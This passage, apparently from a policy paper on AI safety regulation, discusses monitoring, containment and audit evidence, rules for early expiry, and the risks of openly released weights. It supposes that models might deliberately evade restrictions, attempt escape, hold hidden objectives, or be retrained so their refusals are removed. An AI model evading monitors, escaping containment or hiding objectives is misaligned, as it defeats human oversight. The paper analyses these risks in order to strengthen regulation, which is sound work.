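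If a regime lets one kind of evidence make up for the other, companies will be tempted to produce whichever is cheaper. Seth and Sankarapu describe an "incentive gradient", in which commercial speed, national competition and ease of testing all favour simpler checks over internal evidence. Once regulators accept the simpler checks, later rules are likely to include them too. Setting a minimum for each kind of evidence, as ONR does, would limit this, but a regulator would need to avoid setting a minimum for mechanistic evidence that no current method can meet.

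Findings also need a rule for early expiry, in addition to the fixed approval period that Clymer and colleagues propose. The events below are inferences about what should trigger early expiry.

| Finding | What should end it |
|---|---|
| The monitor misses no more than a stated share of attacks | A new or retrained model, or a change to the monitor |
| Containment holds | A change to the network, a more capable model, or any escape |
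| People can follow the model's reasoning | Further training, or a change in how the model reasons |
| An audit found no hidden objective | Retraining, or evidence that the audit method misses such objectives |

A failure in one line of evidence should also prompt a re-examination of the other. If a monitor catches a model deliberately evading a restriction, the developer should repair the restriction and audit the model again. If an audit finds a hidden objective, the developer should review the earlier monitoring records. ONR's rule about faults is a precedent for this, although it applies to two legs about the same software. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend looking for near misses where a failure would be irreversible, so an attempted escape that did no harm should count as a failure too.

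Repeating a full audit after every small update would be slow and expensive. A regulator might use before-and-after comparisons, like those in the pilot that Seth and Sankarapu propose, to decide which updates need a full audit and which need only a short one. Nobody has shown that these comparisons reliably detect a new hidden objective, so short audits would be safest for models that remain under a strong protocol.

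### Openly released weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer control how other people run it. Anyone with suitable hardware can use the model without the developer's monitor, permission limits or means of stopping it. A cloud company can apply its own protocol to an open model it hosts, but the protocol covers only that company's customers.

In the joint calculation, the developer's protocol is then certain to fail for some users, so the chance that both conditions fail rises to 0.05, the chance that the model lacks the property. Because the protocol no longer adds any protection, *a* drops out of the sum and the bound becomes 0.002 + 0.05 = 0.052. This equals the bound for the property argument alone and is 13 times the joint bound for independent failures.

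Even that figure assumes that the model keeps the property. Users can retrain an open model, and some will have a reason to remove its refusals. If retraining is likely enough, the bound on harm from misuse rises towards 1 and becomes useless to the regulator. As with stolen weights, evidence that the original model has no hidden objective would be less affected, but it would not cover what a user deliberately trained the model to do.

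For misuse, the developer would therefore need an inability argument, based on what the model can do after a determined attempt to retrain it.

Open release makes mechanistic work easier. Any researcher can run probes, repeat another team's experiment or look for behaviours that the developer missed, without asking for access. Kane and colleagues used public weights to study Qwen's tendency to pretend to have run code. But if a researcher finds something dangerous after release, the developer cannot recall the copies. A regulator could ask the developer to give independent researchers access to the weights before release, while the model is still running under a protocol and the developer can still decide not to publish them.
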